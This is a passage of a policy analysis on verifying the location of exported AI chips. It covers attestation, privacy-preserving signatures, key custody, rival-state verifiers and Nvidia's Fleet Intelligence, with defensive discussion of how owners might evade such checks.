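- *The version counter* needs enough steps for the chip's working life and protection against anyone running it up. Caliptra has a fuse that turns the version check off altogether, and a verifier must be able to see whether somebody has burned it.
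- *The signature methods* in the read-only code can't change later. Caliptra can require a signature designed to resist quantum computers alongside a conventional one, and a chip that may still be working in the mid-2030s should have both.
- *Physical limits on outgoing data* and permanent memory for the update history are also hardware features, though a location check could start without them.

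The group that controls the second key can choose the neutral member, the number of seats and the threshold later. Expiry dates and the measurements that a treaty would need can also wait, as long as the chip has the circuits to make those measurements.

Under the June text, space for a second key would probably have to come from advice to designers or a later enhancement. If designers leave it out of the chips they start in 2027, adding it will take another hardware generation. Commerce could ask for a public log much sooner, since manufacturers could publish the hash of every release from the first day of the mandate.

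## Limiting what a chip reveals when it is checked

A public firmware log would let outsiders see which code a chip may run. Checks also pose a risk to the chip's owner, because each one sends information about the owner's equipment to someone else.

An ordinary attestation contains much more than a yes or no. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the company's current format includes a unique identifier for the GPU, its model, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, and whether its debugging functions are on. An optional field lists the GPU's physical links to the switches that connect it to neighbouring GPUs. When customers use NVIDIA's remote verifier, the company also collects their IP addresses and certificates that identify each GPU. Any remote verifier can also record the time of each request.

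Most of what a chip reveals when it is checked is harmless in isolation. The model and driver version are hardly secret, although an attacker who sees an old driver version may learn which flaws to try. An IP address often reveals the operator and region, which matters if the site is military. The permanent identifier means little by itself, but it lets a verifier link all of a chip's attestations.

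If a verifier records 8,000 chip identifiers at one address in January, and the same 8,000 plus 3,000 others in April, it learns that the data centre has grown by more than a third. If the extra 3,000 were previously recorded in another city, it also learns where they came from. The switch links may show which GPUs can work closely together. A state would probably guard this combined information most carefully, because it suggests how large a model the state could train and how soon.

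### Signing as one of many

A chip can hide its identity by signing as a member of a group. In a group signature scheme, many private keys match one public key, so a verifier can confirm that a registered chip signed, without learning which one. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes the basic version, in which a manager or another authority can still "open" a signature and name the signer.

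Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes that power. An industry standards body, the Trusted Computing Group, included it in the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip used in ordinary computers. Manufacturers have since built it into millions of chips. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip creates a secret number, *s*, and uses its built-in key to show an issuer that it is genuine.
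2. The issuer certifies the secret without seeing it, which gives the chip a credential.
3. At each check, the verifier sends a nonce and a label, such as "March 2031".
4. The chip computes a tag, *T* = H(*label*)^*s*, where H turns the label into a point on an elliptic curve.
5. The chip and its host computer prove that *T* comes from a certified secret, without revealing the secret or the credential.
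6. The verifier checks the proof against the group's public key.

A chip produces the same tag each time it receives the same label, but nobody can match its tag for March to its tag for April if the two months have different labels. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses this property to limit how often an anonymous device can report. If the verifier always sent the same label, the tag would become a permanent identifier, so the chip's firmware has to require a new label for each period.

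*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues) explains that the TPM runs only a short core protocol and the host does the rest, so the chip has little to do. It also shows that under one proposed repair to the standard, a dishonest chip could hide identifying data in a random number inside its signature without the host noticing, which is a danger for a state using a rival's chips. The paper's own design provably closes that channel, and the standards body has adopted some of the paper's changes.

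The deployed versions of DAA rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. A verifier that archived all the tags might therefore be able to match them years later.

Anonymity can also disappear for commercial reasons. Intel once recommended EPID, its version of DAA, for attestation. It left EPID out of newer data-centre processors mainly because customers preferred ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. In April 2025, Intel shut down its EPID attestation service. Data-centre customers presumably had little reason to hide which of their own machines had produced an attestation. A government that wants anonymous attestation for AI chips will probably have to ask for it.

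### Sealed answers, partial proofs and totals

A cryptographic commitment lets a site fix its records without revealing them. Each month, a site could list its 10,000 chips and their locations, commit to each entry separately and publish one hash of the whole list. It could not change an entry later without changing the hash. The verifier would then choose 300 entries at random for the site to open. If 1% of the entries were false, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the verifier would learn the identities of only 3% of the chips.

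A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a chip could prove that it is within a permitted region without revealing its exact location. In *Private Proofs of When and Where*, Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026) combine such proofs with commitments and mention GPU export controls as a possible use. The prover first commits to a secret encryption key. The verifiers then send timed challenges that cover every place the prover might be. The prover sends an encrypted reply to each challenge, but only the reply for its true position is real. Later it can open the commitment to reveal its position, or prove only that the hidden position lies in the agreed region.

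That scheme is not ready for use between rivals. Its privacy depends on the verifiers following the protocol, and a hostile government might not. It also needs quantum signals to withstand several cheats working together from different places. With ordinary signals, it is secure only against a cheat acting alone. A chip comes close to meeting that condition only while nobody can copy its key.

The time and storage that small zero-knowledge proofs require are no longer a serious obstacle. *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024) reported about two minutes for each use. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) tested eleven signature methods for vehicle messages. Making a proof on a laptop took roughly 20 milliseconds with five of them and between 42 and 922 milliseconds with the other six. Checking a proof took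 about 2 milliseconds with all eleven, so one laptop could check a million in 33 minutes. In *PCC* (2026), proofs about anonymous credentials were 7.3 kB regardless of how complicated the condition was. None of these systems ran on an AI chip, so the figures indicate only the scale. Proofs about AI workloads require far more computation, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies making the proof as the bottleneck.

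Petrie and colleagues suggest a simpler way to prove which region a chip is in. The chip contacts the landmark server, times the reply itself and signs only a statement that it is in an allowed area. It may not have to identify itself to the landmark. But the owner must not be able to slow the chip's clock, because a slow clock would make the landmark seem closer.

If the landmark does the timing, the chip can delay its reply to hide how close it is. If an agreement requires only that a chip be within 1,500 km of the landmark, the signal's round trip can take up to 10 milliseconds. A chip 100 km away could wait until nearly all of that time had passed before replying, and the timing would show little more than that the chip was within the limit.

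Reporting only totals can also protect privacy. Each chip sends a signed receipt to a processor, which reports only the sum or that the sum is below a limit. Both sides have to trust the processor unless the site can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the sum is right.

| Method | What it hides | Main cost | What it needs from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature | Which chip signed | Running an issuer and managing credentials | Its own secret and a processor that can run the protocol |
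| Commitment opened on challenge | Every entry that the verifier doesn't pick | Very little computing, but some disclosure | An ordinary attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the statement | Milliseconds to minutes for small statements | Signed data that the host can use in the proof |
| Location measured by the chip | The distance, and possibly the chip's identity | Very little computing | A protected clock and firmware that the owner can't alter |
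| Aggregate count | Individual chips and sites | A trusted processor or a large proof | A signed receipt |

### Proving a ceiling of 10,000 chips

Suppose a state has registered 1,000,000 chips under an agreement, and one of its sites may hold at most 10,000 of them. The site has 9,400 and does not want to list them or reveal the exact number. Counting tags from the site would not be enough, because its operator could keep extra chips silent. The evidence has to come from the chips everywhere else:

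1. The issuer gives each registered chip one credential, and both sides confirm the total.
2. The verifier announces a label for March.
3. Chips at the other sites answer nearby landmark servers and include their March tags.
4. The verifier counts the different tags and ignores repeats.
5. It subtracts that number from the total:

chips at the site ≤ registered chips − different tags from elsewhere

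If 1,000,000 chips are registered and 990,000 different tags arrive from other sites, at most 10,000 registered chips can be at the site being checked. That site sends nothing, but the other sites reveal how many chips they hold. A trusted processor or a zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing only that at least 990,000 different tags came from elsewhere.

The margin for error is small. The other sites have 990,600 chips, so the proof fails if more than 600 of them are silent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 600 of the chips at these sites would fail in about seven weeks.

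New chips would cause more trouble, because they cannot respond while in transit or in a warehouse. If the number of chips doubled every year and each spent a month between registration and installation, then at any given time about 56,000 of the million would be unable to respond. The parties would therefore need inspectors to count boxed chips and confirm which chips had failed. Inspectors would also have to look for unregistered chips, which the calculation leaves out.

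### One missing chip and one copied key

Counting anonymous tags can support a ceiling on the number of chips, but it is a poor way to catch smugglers. If 999,999 of a million chips responded, BIS would know that one was missing but not who had bought it. Opening sealed entries at random would not help much, since a sample of 300 from 10,000 entries has a 3% chance of including a particular chip.

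BIS could put the chips sold under each export licence into a separate group. With 200 licences for 5,000 chips each, investigators could trace a missing tag to one licence. But smaller groups give less privacy, because BIS would learn how many working chips each buyer had. An authority that could open signatures still could not identify a missing chip, because a chip that does not respond produces no signature.

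Anonymity also makes copied keys dangerous. If someone extracted one chip's key and installed it in 1,000 ordinary computers, a fully anonymous scheme would count those computers as 1,000 chips. Tags prevent this because all 1,000 computers would produce the same tag in March.

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) adds a penalty for reuse. Its system gives each device a fixed number of one-time tokens per period. Each use of a token in effect reveals one point on a secret line that starts at the device's identity. One point is consistent with any identity, but using the same token again reveals a second point, which determines the line and lets the verifier identify the device. Extensions let the verifier also trace the device's other tokens and revoke them. The system can tolerate occasional repeats, which would be useful when a server restarts and loses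 its records. Each use of a token takes 35 of the scheme's main cryptographic operations, or 13 if the limit is one token per period.

EPID lets a verifier exclude a suspect chip without identifying it. The verifier adds data from a suspect signature to a list, and every chip must then prove that it did not produce that signature. Each addition to the list increases the computation needed for every later check.

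One-time tags therefore work well against duplicates, but finding a missing chip still requires each chip to give its name or identify itself as part of a small group. A chip could support both kinds of attestation, with names for export enforcement and tags for a later agreement. It should not send both at once, because a verifier that received a named reply and an anonymous one from the same address in the same second could match them.

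Physical differences between chips can also reveal which one is being checked. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes recognising a rented GPU by a physical fingerprint, without using its key. An agreement that relies on anonymous tags should therefore not let verifiers run their own programs on the chips.

### Sites with no outside connection

Chips at a site with no network link can't answer a ping, but an inspector can bring the verifier to them. The inspector could bring reference values and a list of revoked certificates from outside, run NVIDIA's local verifier with them, and send fresh nonces to a random sample of working chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this kind of check as stronger confirmation than serial numbers, which an owner can forge. To limit what leaves the site, the inspector could leave behind the computer that ran the verifier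 and take away a sheet of paper with the number of chips that passed.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which give an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a selected chip to a place such as a nearby US embassy. They rate the method as highly effective, but the CSET researchers found that mail-in inspections were not secure enough. Whichever view is right, a rival state would be very unlikely to hand chips from its most sensitive data centre to the other side's diplomats.

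A one-way data diode is a compromise between isolation and a normal connection. If the diode points inward, nonces and labels can enter, and staff can read the chips' answers before carrying them out. The answers show that the chips signed after the nonce arrived, but not how quickly, so they can't replace a ping. If the diode points outward, answers can leave but no nonce can enter. The verifier would have to rely on the chip's clock to rule out an answer recorded earlier, and a compromised chip could leak secrets through the diode.

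Dalrymple's proposal to establish location from signed satellite signals works with an inward diode, but it locates the antenna, which may be far from the chip. An owner could leave the antenna at the declared site and relay the signals to the chips through 1,000 km of fibre, adding a delay of about 5 milliseconds. The chip could detect this delay only with an accurate enough clock. A clock that drifts by one part in a million would be off by 5 milliseconds in less than an hour and a half. The method therefore needs a much better clock, or inspectors who can confirm that the antenna and chips are together.

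### When the owner can open the chip

All the cryptographic methods assume that a chip's secret stays inside it. Attackers with physical access have defeated some attestation hardware already in use. Such hardware can still help against a smuggler without a laboratory, but it protects much less against a state that owns the chips. Dalrymple is optimistic about bug-free software but less sure that engineers can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

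One-time tags would not expose a computer that used an extracted key to answer from the declared site, because the key would still be used only once in each period. But with the tags, each extracted key could stand in for only one chip, so hiding 50,000 chips would require extracting that many keys.

That limit holds only if every chip has a different secret key. If a manufacturer gave all its chips the same key to make them anonymous, anyone who extracted it from one chip could imitate any number of chips.

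Scher and Thiergart offer physical inspections and security cameras as an alternative to trusting the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEG devices to need occasional inspections, and point out that inspectors need a register of owners and locations, which rules out complete privacy. States would therefore probably have to tell some inspectors where their chips are, and could use cryptography mainly to hide what happens inside them.

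### What can wait for an update

Firmware and host software can add most of these protections later: group signatures, one-time tags, delayed replies, sealed lists and zero-knowledge proofs. A chip such as the H100 might be able to use its existing key to obtain an anonymous credential, but NVIDIA would have to write the firmware, and the chip's security processor would have to be able to run it.

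Other features have to be in the hardware:

- *A separate secret for each chip*, which the firmware can use but the owner can't read.
- *A good source of random numbers*, since predictable ones could reveal the secret or link signatures.
- *A protected clock*, if the chip is to measure its own distance from a landmark or detect delayed satellite signals.
- *Tamper protection*, which should erase the secret when somebody opens the chip. Engineers could also retrofit it as an enclosure. IFP, a think tank, proposes an open three-year research programme on such hardware, at a cost of about $30 million.

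No update can take back information a verifier has already received. If the first mandate relied on named attestations for three years, BIS or a company could end up with a detailed history of foreign data centres. NVIDIA promises in its notice to delete data when it no longer needs it, but sets no date. Commerce could limit the problem from the start by requiring verifiers to delete detailed records after a fixed time, except those for chips that fail a check.

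## Who holds the keys and runs the verifier

A deletion rule limits what a verifier's operator can store, but the operator also decides which chips pass. That decision depends on keys and lists, which Nvidia creates, signs and updates for its own chips.

### From a fuse to a verdict

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Working from patents, scattered documentation and experiments on the driver, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced the five certificates behind an H100's identity:

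1. Nvidia's root key signs its own certificate and one for the chip's model.
2. The model's key signs a certificate for a provisioner, the authority that certifies individual chips.
3. The provisioner's key signs a certificate for one chip, whose fuses hold a secret identity key from the day of manufacture.
4. When the chip starts up, it derives another key for signing attestations and certifies that key with its identity key.

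The verifier follows this chain back to the root. It gets two of the certificates from the chip and three from the driver. A dishonest owner could have altered the driver, so the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. The files of approved values for the driver and firmware have a separate chain of certificates, which also ends at Nvidia.

According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each request to check whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate (withdrawn it early) names that certificate. If Chinese officials checked American chips this way, Nvidia could see which chips they were checking and when. The officials could avoid this if Nvidia published a complete list of revoked certificates for them to download.

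All of this assumes that nobody has a copy of the identity key. A chip can generate its own secret, or a machine in the factory can write one into it, in which case the machine's operator could keep a copy. The open Caliptra design partly remedies this by letting the data centre add random data to a chip's fuses when it arrives. The chip then derives a new identity from the original secret and the added data. According to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared data-centre designs, a thief with only the factory's secret could not reproduce this identity.

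That protects an owner against the manufacturer. It would not reassure Chinese officials about American chips in an American data centre, because the manufacturer and the owner could pool their secrets. A Chinese inspector would have to add the random data and make sure nobody else could read it.

### What each key allows

| Key or service | What its holder could do | What the holder could not do with it alone |
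|---|---|---|
| Public keys | Check signatures | Sign anything |
| Copy of one chip's identity key | Answer as that chip from anywhere | Answer as any other chip |
| Certifying key | Pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine chip | Change the firmware on real chips |
| Revocation service | Make genuine chips fail, or let a stolen identity keep passing | Stop a chip from computing, unless it needs a pass to run |
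| Key that signs approved values | Put altered or outdated firmware on the approved list | Make a chip run altered firmware |
| Remote verifier | Issue a false verdict, refuse to issue one, or keep records | Forge a chip's signature |

Holding both the firmware-signing key and the key for approved values is more dangerous than holding either alone, because a company with both can release altered firmware that passes every check.

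Certifying keys may also exist in more places than a drafter would expect. According to Nvidia's documentation for its network switches, each manufacturing facility has its own authority for certifying devices. A thief who stole one facility's key could create false device identities without access to Nvidia's headquarters. Nvidia could revoke that authority's certificate, but the genuine devices it had certified would then fail verification too.

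A company that runs a verifier can refuse service without forging anything. Nvidia's *Deployment Guide* warns that customers will eventually need an access key for all production use of its attestation services. Nvidia could then shut out a customer by cancelling its key, and the US government could try to order Nvidia to do so.

### Two verifiers with one source of trust

Adding a second verifier doesn't necessarily reduce this dependence. Intel (2026) runs a service that checks an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs together. The service forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and copies Nvidia's verdict into its own result, though Intel describes the two companies' verifiers as independent. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result for the combined check. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but it still depends on Nvidia's data, as Nvidia's own local verifier does.

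Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, a version that customers run themselves. Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates it highest for local control and the remote service lowest. However, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, Trust Outpost stores copies of Nvidia's data, and access requires an agreement with the company.

A rival could save all the data it needed before relations broke down, but some of it would expire. In Intel's sample results, each GPU's certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999, but the certificates behind the approved values expire in late 2027. After that, the rival would have to get new certificates from Nvidia, ignore the expiry dates or approve firmware itself.

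### Four possible operators

| Operator | How soon it could start | Whom a rival would have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Almost immediately | The company and its home government | One company holds every key |
| National government | Within the mandate's first year, probably through a contractor | That government | The rival has no evidence of its own |
| International body | After years of negotiation | The body's staff and procedures | Spies have a single target |
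| Several independent verifiers | Soon after chips accept more than one | Mainly whoever made the chips' identity keys | Disputes, and more copies of the data |

For export enforcement alone, it makes sense for the manufacturer or a BIS contractor to hold the keys and run the verifier, because BIS has authority over American companies and a one-year deadline to meet.

An international body could watch the factory, which the others can't easily do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a body with staff from each major bloc on site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and customers would receive devices at random so that nobody could steer a doctored batch to a particular buyer. The body would also examine about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the sample would have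 a 63% chance of including at least one. With 3,000 doctored devices, the chance would be 95%.

The same staff could watch the factory create and certify identity keys, which would address the problem of hidden copies. But a body with its own certifying key could forge identities, so its members would have to share control of that key, as they might with firmware updates. The body also wouldn't exist in time for a first mandate.

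### Keys in government hands

Giving a government "the keys" could be anything from harmless to very dangerous, depending on which keys are meant. BIS needs only public keys and a trustworthy clock to enforce an export rule. Public keys are harmless if stolen, though the list linking each one to an owner and address is more sensitive.

Anyone with a copy of a chip's private key could forge its replies, either to hide that the chip is missing or to make an honest owner look like a smuggler by replying from a forbidden country. A certifying key is worse, because a government could use it to certify an office computer as chip number 4,211 while the real chip trained models in an undeclared building. BIS would have little reason to do this while it was only trying to catch smugglers. Under an agreement limiting American AI development, Washington might have a strong reason, and Chinese officials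 would have to plan for that.

Some keys unlock a chip's debugging functions, which engineers use to read its memory. Anyone with such a key might be able to copy a customer's model weights. Opponents of the Chip Security Act fear a repeat of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for US police to read messages. A location check doesn't need this kind of access, so there is no good reason for a mandate to create it.

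Drafters can easily create a power to disable chips by accident. If Nvidia revokes an H100's certificate, the chip fails its check but can still compute, and the customer decides whether to keep using it. If the law or the chip's firmware required a recent pass before any work could start, Nvidia's revocation list would become a kill switch. Drafters can avoid this by ensuring that a chip can still run after failing the check.

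Huizenga's June text doesn't require anyone to hand over private keys, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce demand "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" for the register of exported chips. Public keys would be enough for a register, and reading the phrase to cover private keys would stretch its meaning. The clause on kill switches also covers mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but it doesn't ban them. One added sentence could forbid the government to hold any chip's private key, with almost no loss to enforcement.

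### Whether location data stays with companies

Supporters of the act argue that the government won't see most of the data. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and agencies would have no real-time feed. The group adds that confirming a chip is within about 50 miles of a given place is less intrusive than the records operators already keep of each GPU's power use, which could reveal when they train models.

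The June text lets the Secretary verify a chip's owner and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and require companies to report chips' locations and users for the register. Neither power depends on evidence of wrongdoing. The fund is right that the act doesn't require a continuous feed, but nothing in the text limits how often Commerce may ask, so it could request a new list every week.

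The fund's argument therefore describes what companies would have to report unprompted, but the government could collect more. Commerce might well collect less than it could, since a list of millions of chips would be expensive to protect. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity only when it develops enhanced mechanisms.

A foreign government may see little difference between data held by an American company and data held by the US government, which can probably get the company's data. A better safeguard would be for Commerce to update the register only when a chip changes site or user, and to leave the results of individual pings with the verifier until they expire.

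### Two states checking the same chip

The Open Compute Project's draft would let one chip hold identity certificates from several organisations and answer a verifier for each. Each verifier would have its own root key and would specify in its request which certificate the chip should use. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft.

Nvidia already sells a product with part of this feature. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company's BlueField-3 network processor accepts customers' certificates in additional slots. The security chips that Nvidia uses as a root of trust in some other equipment accept only Nvidia's certificates. This restriction looks more like a product decision than a technical obstacle.

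Suppose the United States and China have declared their chips to each other. A check by both could work like this:

1. Inspectors from both states visit each site and register the chips. Each state signs a certificate for the same public key on each chip.
2. Each state sets up its own landmark servers near the site and runs its own verifier. The verifier has a list of registered chips, a list of approved firmware and a list of that state's landmarks.
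3. Each state sends its own random numbers. The chip signs every reply with the same identity key and includes the date and the name of the state that asked.
4. Each state times the replies to its own servers and reaches its own verdict.
5. Once a week, the two states exchange their verdicts and the signed replies.

If each chip uses the same identity with both states, they can compare results chip by chip. Otherwise, an owner could declare one chip to the Americans as part of one site and to the Chinese as part of another. If the states preferred anonymous tags, they would have to use the same label each month for the tags to match.

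A state could keep the certificates on its own server instead of on the chips, which would help with chips that have no spare slot for them. A certificate in the Open Compute Project's draft takes up about 600 bytes, so certificates for a million chips would fit in 0.6 gigabytes.

The draft also offers a way to tie a certificate to particular firmware. A chip can derive an identity key partly from a fingerprint of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key and the old certificate no longer matches. Each state could then withhold its approval from firmware it hadn't examined. However, every legitimate update would require new certificates from both states.

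Both verifiers still depend on one identity key. If Nvidia had kept a copy, both would accept a forgery made with it. A second verifier protects against false verdicts, unfair revocations and outages, but the states would still need to watch the factory or add their own random data to guard against copied keys.

### When the verifiers disagree

Either side can recheck a signed reply, but not how long it took to arrive, because only the server's operator measured the time. Disputes about the reply itself are therefore much easier to settle than disputes about its timing.

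| Disagreement | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts a signature and the other rejects it | A software fault or an outdated certificate list | Run both verifiers on the same file |
| Only one approves the firmware | Different lists, perhaps because one state has found a flaw | Compare the lists and set a deadline for an update |
| One reply is on time and the other is late | Congestion, a poor route or deliberate delay | Repeat for several days, then inspect |
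| Both replies are on time, but from places too far apart | A copied key, a faulty clock or a dishonest server | Inspect the chip and both servers |

Two honest verifiers can also calculate different distances from identical delays. IAPS proposes that each landmark measure delays to other landmarks at known places, then fit a curve that about 95% of the results fall below. Separate landmark networks would produce different curves. The states could avoid this discrepancy by agreeing on a fixed signal speed, but the estimated areas would be larger.

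The two states also need a rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose each state's verifier wrongly fails one honest chip in 1,000, and a site has 10,000 chips. If a failure on either side counts, about 20 chips will need a second look. If only a failure on both sides counts, the expected number is 0.01, assuming the errors are independent. But requiring both would let a state protect its own chips by always passing them. So a failure reported by either state should be enough to start an inquiry, but any penalty should wait for an inspection.

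### When agreement takes four members

Two states that reach separate verdicts can live with a disagreement. A group of verifiers that maintains one shared register, or issues one licence for a chip to run, has to settle on a single answer. A standard result in distributed computing gives the number of members required. To tolerate *f* faulty members, the group needs

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

members in total. Four members can tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. A faulty member may be silent, broken or dishonest, and may tell different members different things.

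Since *f* members may never answer, the group must be able to decide with only *n* − *f* of them. Any two sets of that size have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. At least one of those shared members must be honest to prevent two contradictory decisions, so *n* − 2*f* must exceed *f*. With four members, any three can decide, and any two sets of three share at least two members, of whom at most one is faulty.

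The rule applies when members have to agree by exchanging messages and either the messages are unsigned or members can't count on every message arriving by a known deadline. With both signatures and reliable deadlines, a smaller group can be enough. If a trusted official counts votes on a yes-or-no question, 2*f* + 1 members are enough, so three members can tolerate one liar.

The number of verifiers a group needs depends on how many one party controls. If the United States and China each ran two of four verifiers, one dishonest state would account for two faulty members, and the group would need seven. The two states could keep two each and invite neutral countries to run the other three. Alternatively, each state could run one of four and two neutral countries could run the rest, as long as neither neutral country sided with a cheating state. Even a group of seven could agree on a false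 record if the chip's identity was forged.

### What to require at the start

A first mandate needs to leave room for a group of seven or a foreign verifier, though it doesn't need to include either. Three inexpensive provisions would help.

Commerce could require companies to publish the protocol, meaning the format of the challenge, the reply and the certificates. Gu and colleagues found little public detail about Nvidia's system, and its patents and a company presentation contradict each other about which processor on the chip produces the attestation report. A foreign verifier wouldn't need to know that, but it would need to know exactly what the chip signs. Nvidia already publishes the code for its local verifier, and IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a page on an internet standards body's wiki, shows how to download approved values for one of Nvidia's network cards. Publishing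 the rest of the format should therefore cost little and take weeks rather than years.

The mandate could require chips to work with more than one accepted verifier and more than one landmark operator. A second verifier could keep checking chips during an outage, but it would need its own copy of the approved values and revocation list. Otherwise it would fail along with the first, as Intel's service can.

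Running two verifiers from the beginning would cost more, give exporters conflicting verdicts, and create another database that could be stolen. Commerce could avoid most of this by requiring companies to demonstrate support for a second verifier but leaving that feature switched off. One test before the final rule would show whether it worked.

Finally, the lists of trusted roots, approved firmware, revoked certificates and landmarks should be replaceable. On a verifier's own computer, these are files that the operator can change in minutes. A list stored on the chip needs more care, because an owner or manufacturer who could edit it might shut out an unwelcome verifier. The Open Compute Project's draft won't settle this for Commerce, because its section on installing certificates is unfinished and it doesn't cover revocation.

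If these details threatened the one-year deadline, Commerce could begin with lists on the verifiers' computers and add slots on the chips later. But designers have to include fuses for extra random data before manufacture, and a chip without them will always depend on the secret it received at the factory.

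## Secrecy against smugglers and openness to rivals

If Commerce requires companies to publish exactly what a chip signs so that a foreign government can build its own verifier, smugglers can read that information too. An enforcement agency may therefore prefer to keep the mechanism secret, but a rival state can't trust a mechanism it isn't allowed to examine. A drafter who thinks only about smuggling could easily choose secrecy without considering whether rival states need to verify the chips.

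The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a well-designed check doesn't depend on most of the secrets an agency might want to keep.

### Secrets a design can do without

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured the equipment. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle much more widely, holding that a system should remain secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the keys. If someone steals one chip's key, the verifier can revoke that chip, but if every chip depends on the same secret design, one leak compromises all of them, and replacing them takes years.

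Design secrets also tend not to last. Many engineers and contractors have to know them, and anyone who buys a chip can study it. Gu and colleagues did this with the H100, and a state laboratory could go much further.

Ping-based location verification fits the principle fairly well because it relies on the speed of light and the chip's key rather than on a secret method.

Publishing a design is risky because attackers may find a flaw before friendly reviewers do. Nobody can patch silicon, so a manufacturer should get outside reviews of its security circuits before it orders the chips. It could also give reviewers a few months with the firmware before publishing it. Keeping a flawed design secret would mostly stop weaker attackers, but an agreement between states has to withstand stronger ones.

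### Secrets that enforcement still needs

An agency can publish its rule for choosing inspection sites while keeping the chosen sites secret. Suppose inspectors visit 10 of 100 sites each month, chosen at random. A site that hides a violation for six months has a 47% chance of a visit in that time, whether or not its owner knows the rule. Publishing the list of ten sites in advance would ruin the inspection. The random draw works like the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because the agency can keep it secret briefly and replace it every month.

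Alarm thresholds are harder to disclose safely. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 45 chips a year would break at a site with 10,000. If BIS announced that it would ignore up to 100 silent chips a year, the owner could sell 55 and report them as broken. BIS could keep the threshold secret, but an owner might discover it by selling a few chips at a time.

A published random rule would work better, and a rival state could adopt the same one. BIS could ask to see the remains of a randomly chosen fifth of all silent chips. If an owner had sold 10 of them, BIS would have an 89% chance of asking for at least one of those 10. At the site with 55 silent chips, BIS would need to check only about 11.

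Hidden trackers can't be made public in this way. US authorities have reportedly concealed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. According to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, the devices were in servers from at least Dell and Supermicro, with Nvidia and AMD accelerators. Resellers in Asia reportedly remove them before sending the hardware on. Such a tracker doesn't work against anyone who knows where to look, though it can still catch a careless reseller.

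Secrecy can also damage trust in the chips. A Chinese engineer who finds an undeclared device behind a server's panel will reasonably wonder what else is hidden in the hardware. A mandate could limit the damage by forbidding undisclosed functions in the chip and its firmware. Investigators could still hide trackers in particular shipments, since an owner who finds a tracker can remove it, unlike a function built into the chip.

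### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is partly open. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, reporting that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in (The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). According to the report, the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet-based services.

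Nvidia published its own description the following day. It presented the software as an opt-in service for keeping GPUs running efficiently, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia released it generally in May 2026, free of charge. The service works roughly like this:

1. The operator of a data centre installs a program called the agent on each computer that hosts GPUs, and registers it with Nvidia's service.
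2. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, level of activity and errors.
3. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the agent also sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's remote verifier for an integrity check, daily or on request.
4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts.

The May description explains the integrity check in detail but doesn't explain how the service calculates a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server telemetry as well as delays.

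Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can read, copy or alter its code. An operator can also save a sample of the agent's output and inspect it before sending anything. But *Architecture* shows that the agent gets its GPU readings through Nvidia's driver and management programs. Nvidia describes the main management program as open source, yet a copy of its installation guide lists a required package for that program with "proprietary" in the name, so at least some of this software appears to be closed. Nvidia's promise of openness does not cover the cloud service or the chip's firmware.

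This arrangement mainly reassures the operator, who can see what leaves the building. A Chinese official checking an American data centre would worry that the operator, who controls the host computer, could install an altered agent. The GPU's signature would protect the integrity measurements, but Nvidia describes no such signature on the other readings. The official would also have to trust the firmware that produced the measurements and the service that checked them.

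Some of the location data is reported by the operator and not verified. Operators group their machines into "compute zones", which can represent data centres or countries. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the zone's name now comes from the agent, where the operator enters it during installation. A zone called "Johor" therefore doesn't prove that its machines are in Johor. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list separate location fields for a machine and for its zone, and an auditor would need to know which of them are based on measurements.

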